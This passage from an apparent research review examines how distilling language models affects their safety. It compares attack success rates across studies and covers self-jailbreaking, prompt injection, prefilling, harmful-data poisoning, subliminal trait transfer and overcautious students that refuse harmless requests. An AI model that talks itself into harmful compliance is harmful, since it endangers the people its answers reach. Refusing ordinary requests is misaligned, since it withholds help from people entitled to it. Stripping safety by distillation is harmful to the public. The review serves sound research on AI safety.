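| Llama | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama | HarmBench | 12.2 | 12.2 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 17.8 or 28.7 | 53.2 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma | HarmBench | 11.6 | 20.4 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 35.2 | 41.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 31.9 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

(The paper gives two different figures for Gemma's plain fine-tuning on SORRY-Bench.)

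Distillation with the chat template made every student less safe on every test. The Llama student's attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench rose from 12.18% to 39.75%, and Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench rose by 35 percentage points. ASR rose less on the other two tests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, by 1.5 to 8.3 points.

Training on the teacher's probabilities did not clearly make the students safer than fine-tuning did. With the chat template, the distilled student did better than the fine-tuned one in three of the six comparisons above, by less than two points, and worse in the other three, by 2, 6 and 17 points. Several of the fine-tuning scores on AdvBench and JailbreakBench look like fractions printed as percentages, so those tests are inconclusive.

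The students also probably lacked a safe teacher to imitate. The main text describes the teachers as ordinary instruction-tuned models, but an appendix calls them fine-tuned, and their scores fit the appendix's description better. The Llama teacher scored 30.4 for instruction-following, compared with 20.2 for the same 8-billion-parameter model as released. This matters because fine-tuning on Dolly made the large models less safe too. Fine-tuning with the chat template raised Gemma 9B's SORRY-Bench ASR from 12.1% to 46.4%. The Qwen teacher, at 38.8%, was already slightly less safe than its student. So the experiment is good evidence that this kind of distillation reduces safety, but it doesn't show how much a teacher with its safety training intact would have helped.

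### Which template causes the loss?

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause. To test this, they gave teacher and student different templates. The next table shows the ASR (%) for each combination.

| Student's template | Teacher's template | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before distillation) | | 26.7 | 12.2 | 16.0 | 11.6 |
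| Plain | Plain | 27.4 | 29.8 | 19.2 | 14.3 |
| Plain | Chat | 26.4 | 11.4 | 16.9 | 12.5 |
| Chat | Plain | 28.3 | 13.4 | 18.3 | 12.8 |
| Chat | Chat | 30.9 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 19.6 |

These numbers don't really support the conclusion that the student's template is the main cause. When the teacher used the plain template, a chat-template student's ASR rose by only 1.2 to 2.3 points. The large safety losses came when both models used the chat template, and the researchers call that matched setting the primary source of the damage.

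This is stranger when compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma's SORRY-Bench ASR was 53.2% when it trained on chat-formatted answers without a teacher, but 18.3% when a plain-template teacher supplied half of the loss. Adding the mismatched teacher seems to have prevented nearly all the damage. Perhaps the teacher's probabilities kept the student close to its original behaviour, or the two halves of the loss conflicted and the student learned less. Instruction-following scores for the mismatched students would help distinguish these explanations, but Budathoki and colleagues report only safety scores for them.

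Llama's HarmBench ASR of 29.8% with the plain template on both sides is probably unrepresentative, since it was only 12.6% with reverse KL and 12.5% when the researchers combined the two divergences. The chat-template result is more robust. Reverse KL lowered it from 39.8% to 26.6%, which is still more than double the starting rate, and Gemma and Qwen also did worse with the chat template. The rise to 39.8% is therefore at the high end of what this recipe produces.

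Training with the plain template seems to protect the student mainly when users keep to the chat template. This protection is weak, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose the format. Budathoki and colleagues suggest plain-template training for cases where safety is the priority, but when they put the SORRY-Bench requests to the plain-trained students in the plain format, ASR was far above that of the original models in the same format: 50.6% against 35.2% for Llama, 41.0% against 19.9% for Gemma and 57.7% against 44.9% for Qwen.

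Plain-trained students also learned less of the task. Their answers scored about 24 to 25 for overlap with the reference answers, compared with 29 to 30 for chat-trained students. Mixing the two formats recovered most of the lost task performance but also brought back much of the harm. With half the examples in each format, Gemma scored 29.6 on the task and had a SORRY-Bench ASR of 38.9%.

The students' activations changed in a similar pattern. After chat-template distillation, the cosine similarity between the student's refusal direction and the original one was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama, compared with at least 0.97 for all three after plain-template distillation. These measurements used chat-formatted prompts, so the damage that appeared in the plain format would not show up in them. In a small test on 40 harmful prompts, erasing the refusal direction from the chat-trained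 Gemma raised its ASR from 25% to 62.5%, so distillation had evidently weakened that student's refusals without removing the mechanism behind them.

### A medical student with little safety to lose

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, report an even higher rate of unsafe answers. They asked whether an attacker who could only send questions to a medical model could copy its knowledge without its safety behaviour. They collected answers from the medical language model Meditron-7B to questions from public datasets, and used LoRA to train Llama 3 8B on 25,000 harmless question-and-answer pairs, at a cost of about $12.

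The researchers tested the models on 50 harmful medical prompts, such as a request to explain how to forge a medical licence. A safety classifier judged 86% of the student's answers unsafe, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for Llama 3 8B before distillation. On 5,000 automatically generated prompts, the rates were closer together, at 65.3% for the student, 48.9% for Meditron and 47.7% for the original Llama.

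This is weak evidence about the loss of existing safety, because the student had little to begin with. Jahan and Sun started from what they call the untuned Llama 3 8B, apparently the pretrained model and not Meta's instruction-tuned version. Before distillation, it failed to refuse 78% of the 50 prompts, but only 46% of its answers were unsafe. At least 32% of its answers were therefore neither refusals nor harmful, as often happens when pretrained models ramble or miss the point. Training on medical answers probably taught it to respond directly, including to harmful questions. The share of unsafe answers was 76% after training on 5,000 pairs and 86% after training on 10,000.

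Meditron wasn't especially safe either. The classifier judged two-thirds of its answers unsafe, although the researchers found that it failed to refuse only 14% of the prompts. Those figures are hard to reconcile unless the classifier flagged many of its refusals and warnings.

Jahan and Sun sum up their findings as "skills transfer, but safety does not", but the evidence that skills transfer is also mixed. On BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, the student's answers to harmless questions were less like Meditron's than the untuned Llama's were (0.42 against 0.50). On another measure they were slightly more alike (0.35 against 0.32). The study does establish that training on harmless medical answers doesn't teach an unprotected model to refuse, and can make it more willing to help with harmful requests.

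### DeepSeek's distilled models

The same question about the starting model applies to the best-known distilled models, the six that DeepSeek trained on samples from R1. DeepSeek's model card shows that five started from models without general instruction tuning, such as Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Only the 70-billion-parameter model started from an instruction-tuned one, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Researchers often compare the distilled models with the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama and attribute any difference to distillation. For the five, this compares two descendants of the same pretrained model rather than one model before and after distillation.

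Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter pair and R1 itself in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. The table gives the percentage of unsafe outcomes.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled 70B | R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break regulations or company policies | 47.1 | 54.0 | 48.4 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 72.9 | 77.7 | 92.6 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 29.6 | 56.8 | 50.4 |
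| Phishing conversations | 96.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Instructions injected into the prompt | 25.1 | 39.0 | 40.2 |
| Disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks) | 82.1 | 74.6 | 73.9 |

Zhou and colleagues write that the distilled model was less safe in all their tests, but it did better on jailbreaks. Its unsafe answers could also be more useful to an attacker. In the phishing test, a judge model rated the distilled model's skill at manipulation 1.96 out of 5, compared with 1.61 for the original Llama.

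On all six tests, the student differed from the original Llama in the same direction as its teacher, R1, did. That fits the idea that the student imitated R1's behaviour, good and bad. Zhou and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning damaged Llama's existing safety training. Both explanations predict the results of the first five tests, because R1 was less safe than Llama on those. Only the jailbreak test distinguishes between them, and it favours imitation, but one test is weak evidence. The student was also less safe than both Llama and R1 on two of the tests, which imitation alone would not explain.

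Results in Chinese are more mixed. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested all six models on a Chinese safety benchmark. The 70-billion-parameter student identified risky content in multiple-choice questions with 82.6% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the original model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. But when asked risky questions directly, the student gave harmful answers 3.5% of the time, compared with 6.9% for the original. Four of the six students were worse than their originals at identifying risks, and four gave harmful answers less often. The paper treats instruction-tuned models as the starting point for all six, so for the smaller models these differences can't measure what distillation removed.

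The same problem affects a much larger gap in a study of more than 120 models, *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026). *aiXamine* gave Llama 3.1 8B a safety score of 96.6 out of 100 and DeepSeek's distilled version 73.4. Their scores for resisting jailbreaks were 55.4 and 43.9. The higher scores almost certainly belong to Meta's instruction-tuned model, but DeepSeek started from the pretrained one. So R1's samples seem to have given the pretrained Llama less safety than Meta's own training did. That is different from distillation removing safety the model already had.

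Deniz and colleagues put more weight on a fall in "adversarial robustness" from 56.9 to 2.6 for the same pair. That score comes from tests such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative after someone has altered its wording to confuse the model, so it has little to do with refusals.

### How harmless reasoning can undo refusals

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide cleaner evidence in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They started with safety-trained models and did the further training themselves, using 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning distilled from DeepSeek models. On 300 harmful prompts, the share of harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

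The effect was not universal. Zhu and colleagues looked for models whose safety fell while their reasoning held steady or improved, and Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B did not fit this pattern. This does not mean that all three preserved their safety, because a model whose reasoning got worse would not fit the pattern either. Gemma's safety results were mixed. Ministral did not give more harmful answers on the same prompts, but its reasoning deteriorated badly.

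In the two smaller Qwen models, distillation affected the decision to refuse more than the ability to recognise harm. Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' activations. After distillation, the classifiers could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, but they could no longer predict refusals any better than always guessing the more common outcome would. This is consistent with the models representing harmfulness and refusal separately.

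In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found a similar split in a wider range of reasoning models, including DeepSeek's distilled ones. The models answered 60% to 95% of 313 harmful requests, compared with under 5% for the models the researchers treated as their bases. Yet when asked to classify the same requests, they labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. One of the clearest cases is s1.1-7B, which was made by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training, on only 1,000 harmless reasoning examples.

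The models' written reasoning shows one way this can happen. A model asked how to steal credit card details from a shop might note that this is illegal, then assume that the user is a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the prompt suggests this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. They examined 102 cases by pausing the model at such a sentence and making it write a different one. The original sentences shifted the model's activations towards compliance and away from perceiving harm, while the replacements caused almost no shift. Self-jailbreaking appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful requests that succeeded, depending on the model, so it leaves many failures unexplained.

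Yong and Bach also observed this behaviour without a teacher, in models whose reasoning training used only reinforcement learning. So at least some of the loss of safety in reasoning models probably comes from learning to work through every request at length, and distillation is one of several ways to teach that.

Zhu and colleagues offer a possible explanation inside the model. They estimated one direction in the activations that separates refusing from complying and another that separates correct from incorrect reasoning. In the middle and later layers these pointed slightly in opposite directions, with a mean cosine similarity of about −0.13, so moving towards better reasoning could also move the model away from refusal. For the layer $\ell$, they measured the movement along the safety direction $\hat{S}_\ell$ as

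$$d_\ell = (h_{\text{after},\ell} - h_{\text{before},\ell}) \cdot \hat{S}_\ell,$$

where $h$ is the layer's activations on a harmful prompt. In the layers most involved in refusal, the 7-billion-parameter model moved consistently away from it. In the 3-billion-parameter model the movements went both ways and averaged almost zero, although it lost about as much safety. The explanation therefore fits one model better than the other. Still, when the researchers added a penalty on $d_\ell^2$ to the training loss, both models regained their safety and kept their reasoning scores. That makes it a promising remedy for developers who have the student's original weights and would rather not add refusals to the data.

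### Do unauthorised copies lack the original's safeguards?

AI companies have a commercial interest in this question as well as a safety one, because competitors can use distillation to copy their models without permission. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers founded, warns that such copies keep the original model's coding skill but almost none of its safety training. It reports no tests to support this.

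The claim is true of safeguards outside the model, such as filters on a company's servers or checks on who is using an account, since a model's answers don't contain them. For safety behaviour trained into the weights, whether it holds depends on what the copier collects. Someone who wants coding and reasoning skills will mostly send harmless questions, and none of the experiments above shows a student learning from harmless answers to refuse. But ordinary conversations also include refusals, and Gudibande and colleagues found that the early ChatGPT imitations became more cautious by training on them.

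A student can also have safety behaviour that it did not learn from its teacher. A student built from an instruction-tuned model starts with that model's refusals, and distillation on harmless answers usually removes only some of them. Even the Gemma student with the largest drop in refusals refused about half of the SORRY-Bench requests and 96% of those in AdvBench. A student built from a model that has only been pretrained starts with much less safety behaviour to preserve.

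A small amount of safety data can restore refusals. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning mixed into its 1,000 ordinary ones. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. So someone who copies a model through distillation can probably make the copy safe with very little extra effort, but could also train away any refusals it inherited.

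## Does it help if the teacher corrects the student's own answers?

Most of the students described so far trained off-policy, on text that someone else had written, usually the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's own answers. This could transfer safety better, because an unsafe student often gets partway into a harmful answer, and the teacher's scores can train it to break off such an answer as well as to avoid starting one. In direct comparisons, on-policy students have usually ended up safer than off-policy ones. But the benefit depends heavily on the teacher, and many of the students also began to refuse more harmless requests.

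### A half-written harmful answer

A made-up example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a student has written half of a harmful answer. From there it continues with probability 0.8 and turns back with probability 0.2. Given the same half-written answer, the teacher would continue with probability 0.1 and turn back with probability 0.9. If we treat this as a single choice between two outcomes, the reverse KL is

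$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.9} \approx 1.36$$

and the forward KL is

$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} \approx 1.15.$$

The two penalties are similar, but training reaches this point far more often when the student writes the answers. If the student reaches it in 60% of its samples, the expected on-policy signal is 0.6 × 1.36, or about 0.82. If the teacher reaches it in 1% of its samples, the expected off-policy signal is 0.01 × 1.15, or about 0.011. The on-policy signal is therefore roughly 70 times larger, and the direction of the KL accounts for a factor of only about 1.2. The on-policy signal shrinks as the student improves, because the student then writes fewer harmful answers.

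The example also assumes that the teacher can still switch to a safe answer after an unsafe beginning. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a student start an answer and the teacher finish it, then measuring the share of finished answers that were safe. This "Teacher Rescue Rate" fell sharply as the student's part got longer, so 0.9 may be too high late in an answer. The teacher in that test was only the student's original model with a safety instruction added, and a teacher with more robust safety training might do better.

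Letting the student write longer answers in training did not always make it safer. A 1.7-billion-parameter student had an attack success rate of 19.7% when its training answers were capped at 32 tokens, 14.9% at 512 tokens and 17.2% at 1,024. The rate was 13.9% when training started with short answers and allowed longer ones once the teacher could rescue at least 75% of them.

### Safety learned in pretraining

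Shang and colleagues provide the most informative comparison of the two kinds of distillation. They asked whether the safety that their teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, learned in pretraining could pass to a student with ordinary pretraining. SafeLM's developers rewrote moderately unsafe web pages as safer text with more context, and turned the worst pages into educational articles and dialogues that end in a refusal. A student that inherited the teacher's robustness without its poor general ability would be very useful.

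The first student was SmolLM2-1.7B, the teacher's ordinarily pretrained counterpart. It wrote answers of up to 256 tokens to prompts from the teacher's safety data, and the teacher scored them. The full loss was

$$L = 0.7\,L_{\text{on}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{instr}},$$

where $L_{\text{instr}}$ is the cross-entropy on a set of instruction data that includes many safety examples. All the students received these data, so none of them learned safety from distillation alone. The researchers then fine-tuned every model for one pass through the GSM8K mathematics problems. The table gives average ASR (%) on four sets of harmful requests before and after that fine-tuning, and average accuracy (%) on four tests of general ability.

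| Model | ASR before | ASR after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained teacher, after post-training | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.42 |
| Ordinary safety post-training, no distillation | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.00 |
| Off-policy student of the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.51 |
| On-policy student of a post-trained teacher | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.12 |
| On-policy student of the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.20 |

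Only the on-policy student of the safety-pretrained teacher stayed fairly safe. It had the lowest attack success rate of the students on all four tests, and it did not inherit the teacher's weakness in general ability. Neither on-policy training nor a robust teacher was enough alone. An on-policy student whose teacher had learned safety only in post-training lost its refusals as easily as a model with no distillation, and the off-policy student of the safety-pretrained teacher was also less safe.

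The student's token probabilities fit the reasoning in the worked example. Shang and colleagues looked at the places where the original SmolLM2 wrote harmful words after harmful prompts. On-policy distillation reduced the probability of those words nearly to the safety-pretrained model's level, a far larger reduction than off-policy distillation achieved.

The on-policy student trained with reverse KL and the off-policy student with forward KL, so some of the gap between them could come from the direction of the KL. This is probably not the main cause, since Liu and colleagues got their best results using forward KL on student-written text, but they used different models and a different kind of teacher. Training SmolLM2 on its own text with forward KL would show how much the direction matters.

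Larger students from the Llama family gained less, even when the researchers matched their tokens to the teacher's by the text they covered.

| Student | Training | ASR before | ASR after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary safety post-training | 0.55 | 18.74 | 51.29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | On-policy, matched by text | 1.70 | 11.57 | 51.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | On-policy, matched by position | 1.05 | 23.58 | 49.12 |
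| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary safety post-training | 0.47 | 16.66 | 52.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | On-policy, matched by text | 0.44 | 11.86 | 54.51 |

Matching tokens by position alone made the 3-billion-parameter student less robust than ordinary post-training did. The result for the 8-billion-parameter student is weaker than its average suggests. Almost all of its advantage comes from TDC, a set of requests from a competition, where its ASR after fine-tuning was 10%, compared with 28% for ordinary post-training. TDC scores move in steps of two points, so the set probably has only about 50 requests. On the other three tests, the student's ASR averaged 12.5%, compared with 12.9% for ordinary post-training.

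The instruction data also contributed to the robustness. When Shang and colleagues trained the smaller Llama on the distillation loss alone, mathematics fine-tuning raised its ASR by 13.49 points. The rise was 9.87 points with the instruction data and 18.19 points after ordinary post-training. So distillation seems to make this student more robust even without the safety examples, but it works better with them.

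The inherited robustness did not withstand an attacker who added harmful data to the later fine-tuning. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful question-and-answer pairs from the public BeaverTails dataset, then tested the 1.7-billion-parameter models on 500 new harmful questions from it. With no harmful data, the on-policy student's ASR was 21.4%, compared with 38.4% for ordinary post-training. With 10% harmful data, the figures rose to 51.0% and 57.4%, and at 20% or more the student had no advantage. The safety-pretrained model had an ASR of 23.2% at 20% harmful data, so the student had inherited only part of its robustness.

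Shang and colleagues also tried the method on a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Fine-tuning on science questions raised the ASR from 0% to 33.26% in the version given ordinary safety training, but only to 8.82% in the version distilled from the same text-only teacher.

Another experiment used distillation to remove knowledge that the teacher lacked. The teacher's developers had kept dangerous biology out of its pretraining data, but the student knew some of this material. After distillation, the student scored 31.3% on a test of it, and 32.0% after fine-tuning on mathematics. A standard method for removing knowledge gave a lower score at first, 28.1%, but the score rose to 36.3% after fine-tuning. The distilled student's stability came with lower general ability, at 51.4% against 56.9%.

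All the refusal results come from one safety-pretrained teacher, because few such models are available. A developer also needs prompts from the teacher's safety data.

### The student as its own teacher

Developers without a safer teacher can make one from the student. In self-distillation, the teacher is a frozen copy of the same model with something added that makes it more careful, such as a safety instruction $c$:

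$$p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) = p_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $p_0$ is the model before training. The student sees the prompt $x$ without the instruction, so it has to learn to behave as if the instruction were there. This works only if the model can already refuse when told to, so self-distillation mostly brings out behaviour the model already has.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called OPSA. The teacher gets an instruction that encourages refusal when the prompt is harmful and one that encourages helpfulness when it is harmless. To choose the refusal instruction, the researchers compared how often each of 30 candidates turned the model's unsafe answers into safe ones. They ran full training with three of the candidates, whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In each of three models,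 an instruction with a higher rate produced a safer student.

The table compares OPSA with ThinkSafe, an off-policy form of self-distillation, on average ASR and over-refusal (both %) for five reasoning models. In ThinkSafe, the model writes safe answers in advance with the help of a refusal instruction, and the student trains on them.

| Model | ASR before | ASR, off-policy | ASR, on-policy | Over-refusal, off-policy | Over-refusal, on-policy |
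|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 | 19.0 | 15.4 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 13.9 | 6.3 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 4.1 |

On-policy training gave a lower attack success rate than off-policy training in four of the five models, and its students scored 3.0 points higher on average in tests of reasoning and coding. But both methods increased over-refusal, since all five models had refused fewer than 2% of harmless prompts before training. Qwen3-1.7B had the largest safety advantage from on-policy training, but it was also the only model that refused more harmless prompts after on-policy training than after off-policy training, so some of that advantage probably comes from a greater tendency to refuse.

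Liu and colleagues ran the same two methods on three models. OPSA again produced the safer students, with an ASR of 11.3% against 20.5% for Qwen3-1.7B, but this time it increased over-refusal more than the other method did in all three models. The over-refusal rates were 10.6% against 2.6% for Qwen3-1.7B, 6.4% against 2.8% for Qwen3-4B and 12.6% against 4.2% for a 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1. The studies used partly different harmless prompts, and Liu and colleagues counted anything short of full compliance as a refusal. So OPSA's safety advantage seems fairly solid, but its effect on over-refusal depends on the test.

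It is also unclear how much of the safety advantage comes from the student writing its own text. OPSA's students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, while ThinkSafe's learned from sampled answers. The OPSA researchers had also searched for an effective instruction.

Most of the teacher's corrections concerned how an answer begins. Fu and colleagues compared the instructed teacher with the original model on 500 harmful examples. The two models' probabilities differed most in the first ten tokens, especially on words such as "Sure" and "Here", and the difference faded after about 30 tokens. This matches what Qi and colleagues found about ordinary safety training. It also suggests that learning to abandon a harmful answer midway may contribute less to the benefit than the worked example implies.

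Still, OPSA students did learn to stop after starting a harmful reply. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of a harmful reply and has the model continue it. OPSA did better than ThinkSafe against this attack in all five models, reducing ASR from 14.3% to 3.6% for R1-Distill-1.5B and from 3.8% to zero for Qwen3-1.7B. Against PAIR's rewritten requests, however, it did better in two models and worse in three.

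Liu and colleagues found that much of what a student learns from an instructed teacher has little to do with safety. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between teacher and student, but at 71% of those tokens the two differed in, for example, grammar, phrasing or confidence. Their method, EOPSA, therefore trains only on tokens where the teacher turns towards refusal, starts to consider the user's intent, or mentions a risk. For Qwen3-1.7B, this left about seven tokens per answer, compared with about 650 in standard self-distillation. ASR was 8.9% instead of 16.5%, with slightly better reasoning and slightly less over-refusal. On a 32-billion-parameter model, ASR fell from 26.0% to 0.3%, but over-refusal rose from 1.4% to 7.4%.

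A student can become safer than the instructed model that taught it. The safety gains of EOPSA's two Qwen students were 137% and 103% of what their teachers gained from the added instruction. In a test with standard self-distillation, replacing the teacher with the improved student and continuing to train lowered the attack success rate (ASR) further, from 16.5% to 8.4%, but also lowered the average reasoning score from 60.5% to 55.4%.

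### Written policies and steering

The added instruction can also be a whole safety policy. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a strong language model write requests that would break a given policy, then kept those where the policy most changed their own model's behaviour. The student answered these without seeing the policy, and a copy of the student with the policy in its prompt scored the answers.

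The next table compares this with two other ways to use a policy. The first leaves the policy in the model's prompt. The second fine-tunes the model off-policy, on safe answers that the stronger model wrote. Each cell gives ASR (%), followed by the score on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A higher XSTest score means less over-refusal.

| Model | Original | Policy in the prompt | Fine-tuned on safe answers | On-policy |
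|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.3 / 92.0 | 8.2 / 68.8 | 5.6 / 73.2 | 4.7 / 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 / 94.4 | 19.3 / 85.2 | 8.0 / 81.6 | 7.0 / 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.9 / 96.4 | 7.5 / 82.4 | 3.7 / 80.0 | 3.0 / 90.4 |

On-policy training reduced the attack success rate only slightly more than fine-tuning on safe answers did, but it caused much less over-refusal and preserved general ability better. It also beat the model with the policy in its prompt on both measures, even though that model is essentially the teacher. However, these tests cover harmful requests in general, so they don't show whether the student learned the policy's particular rules or just became better at recognising harm.

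*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) creates a teacher without any instruction by adding the refusal direction to the model's activations. The steered teacher refuses nearly everything, even harmless requests, so the student should not copy it completely. The researchers trained the student on only 100 prompts, all harmful, and limited the loss to 50 tokens that the steering made more likely, such as "illegal" and "unethical".

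Teacher correction reduced the average attack success rate from 4.59% to 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.87% to 0.91% for Qwen3-4B. Two Llama models improved less, from 5.26% to 4.06% and from 3.75% to 3.54%. General ability changed by less than one point in all four models. None of the reported tests measures over-refusal directly, a serious gap with a teacher like this one. But the students' scores barely fell on a test of answering ordinary instructions, so they can't have started refusing everyday requests on a large scale.

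When Li and colleagues picked the training tokens using text from the unsteered Llama-3-8B, the list consisted mostly of formatting such as blank lines. Training on those tokens raised the model's attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 1% to 75%.

In these experiments, reverse KL preserved mathematics and coding skills better than forward KL, but Liu and colleagues found forward KL better for both safety and reasoning. The better choice probably depends on the teacher and on which tokens the student trains on.

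### When the teacher is too cautious

A safety instruction can make the teacher less useful, and the student then learns to be less useful too. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* when they gave Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, a set of written safety principles and used it to teach a copy of itself.

The student became safer on most tests, and its score on one rose from 68.6% to 99.5%. But when judges compared its answers with the original model's for helpfulness, the student won only 25.0% of the time on one set of prompts and 21.6% on another. A 50% win rate would mean no change. Its answers were shorter, less varied and more like stock refusals. For example, when asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and condemned them, while the student opened by declining to help.

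The researchers found that the student's answers shared very few words with its teacher's principles, so it was not simply repeating them. They traced the student's short, cautious answers to the teacher, whose own answers had become that way once it had the principles in its prompt. Reverse KL then made this worse because it is mode-seeking. Adding some forward KL preserved most of the helpfulness but lost most of the safety gain.

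Wen and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation. Let $\rho$ be the cosine similarity between a direction for expressive answers and a direction for the safety constraint. If the student goes past the safety limit by an amount $d$, the correction also changes its expressiveness by roughly

$$v \approx k\,\frac{\rho}{1 - \rho^2}\,d,$$

with $k$ positive. When $\rho$ is zero nothing spills over, and when it is negative the student becomes less expressive. The derivation assumes a negative $\rho$, so it describes a way the collapse could happen and is not separate evidence for it.

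The remedy, COPSD, is to retrain the teacher first. With the principles in its prompt, the teacher is trained on a mixture of the original model's own answers to ordinary requests and safe answers from stronger models, reworded by the original model. The resulting student beat the original model 77.8% of the time for safety and 81.3% for helpfulness. On one of the other safety tests, though, it scored 81.1%, compared with 91.7% for the overcautious student. Because the training also used stronger models' answers, the improvement can't be attributed to self-distillation alone.

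The remedy was also easy to get wrong. Training the teacher for five passes through the data instead of two reduced the student's safety win rate from 77.8% to 55.7%. Leaving out the model's own answers lowered the student's score on a visual mathematics test from 72.7% to 64.6%.

OPSA's students showed no comparable collapse, perhaps because Fu and colleagues mixed forward and reverse KL divergence and gave the teacher a separate instruction for harmless prompts. Their tests could have missed a milder collapse, though, because they covered refusals, reasoning and coding but not how full or helpful the answers to sensitive questions were.

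### Separate teachers for safety and skill

A developer who wants to restore safety after fine-tuning often already has a suitable teacher in the model from before the fine-tuning, but that model lacks the new skill. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) solve this in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* by using one teacher for safety and another for the new skill.

Researchers considered an attacker who hides harmful examples in otherwise useful training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a mixture of database queries and 1,500 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate to about 62%. To repair the model, they trained a copy of it as the student of two frozen teachers. The student learned from the original chat model on harmful prompts, and from the compromised model on database tasks, since that model had the database skill.

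With the model's own chat template, this method reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to about 2%, and accuracy on database queries stayed at about 60%. The same method left ASR at 7% to 11% for Qwen2.5-7B and 5% to 6% for Gemma 2 9B. Four other repair methods often left the model unsafe or destroyed the skill, especially when the developer used a different prompt template from the attacker's.

Removing the skill teacher lowered Llama's accuracy on database queries from 60.7% to 56.3% and hardly changed the attack success rate. Replacing it with a teacher that had never seen the harmful data raised accuracy to 69.2%, but that requires another training run.

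Despite the paper's title, the student does not write anything in the published training procedure. The teachers score stored examples, so this is off-policy distillation in the usual sense. The safety teacher may still get some unsafe text to correct, because the harmful prompts come from BeaverTails, which includes harmful answers. The experiment provides good evidence for using separate teachers, but little evidence about whether students should train on their own text.

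The repaired model's safety also depended on the prompt format. A repaired Llama had an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.4% with its chat template and 19.7% with a plain one. Its teacher, the original chat model, already had an ASR of 18.6% with the plain template, so the student had recovered nearly all of its teacher's safety. Guo and colleagues nevertheless treat the 19.7% as a remaining weakness of the repair.

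## Can a teacher pass on traits that do not appear in the data?

In the earlier experiments, when a student became more or less safe, its training data usually offered some explanation, such as plain refusals, evasive answers or long reasoning about every request. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. For example, a teacher that names the owl as its favourite animal writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists starts to name the owl too. Hostility towards people can pass the same way. The effect is strong when teacher and student share a base model, and usually weak or undetectable when they don't.

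### From numbers to owls

The main experiments come from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, Nature, April 2026). *Subliminal Learning* had reported most of the results in July 2025. All the language-model experiments follow the same steps.

1. The researchers give a model a trait, either through an instruction in its prompt or by fine-tuning. This model is the teacher.
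2. The teacher answers prompts that have nothing to do with the trait, such as a request to continue a list of numbers.
3. A filter deletes answers in the wrong format and, in some experiments, anything with a possible connection to the trait.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student questions that would reveal the trait.

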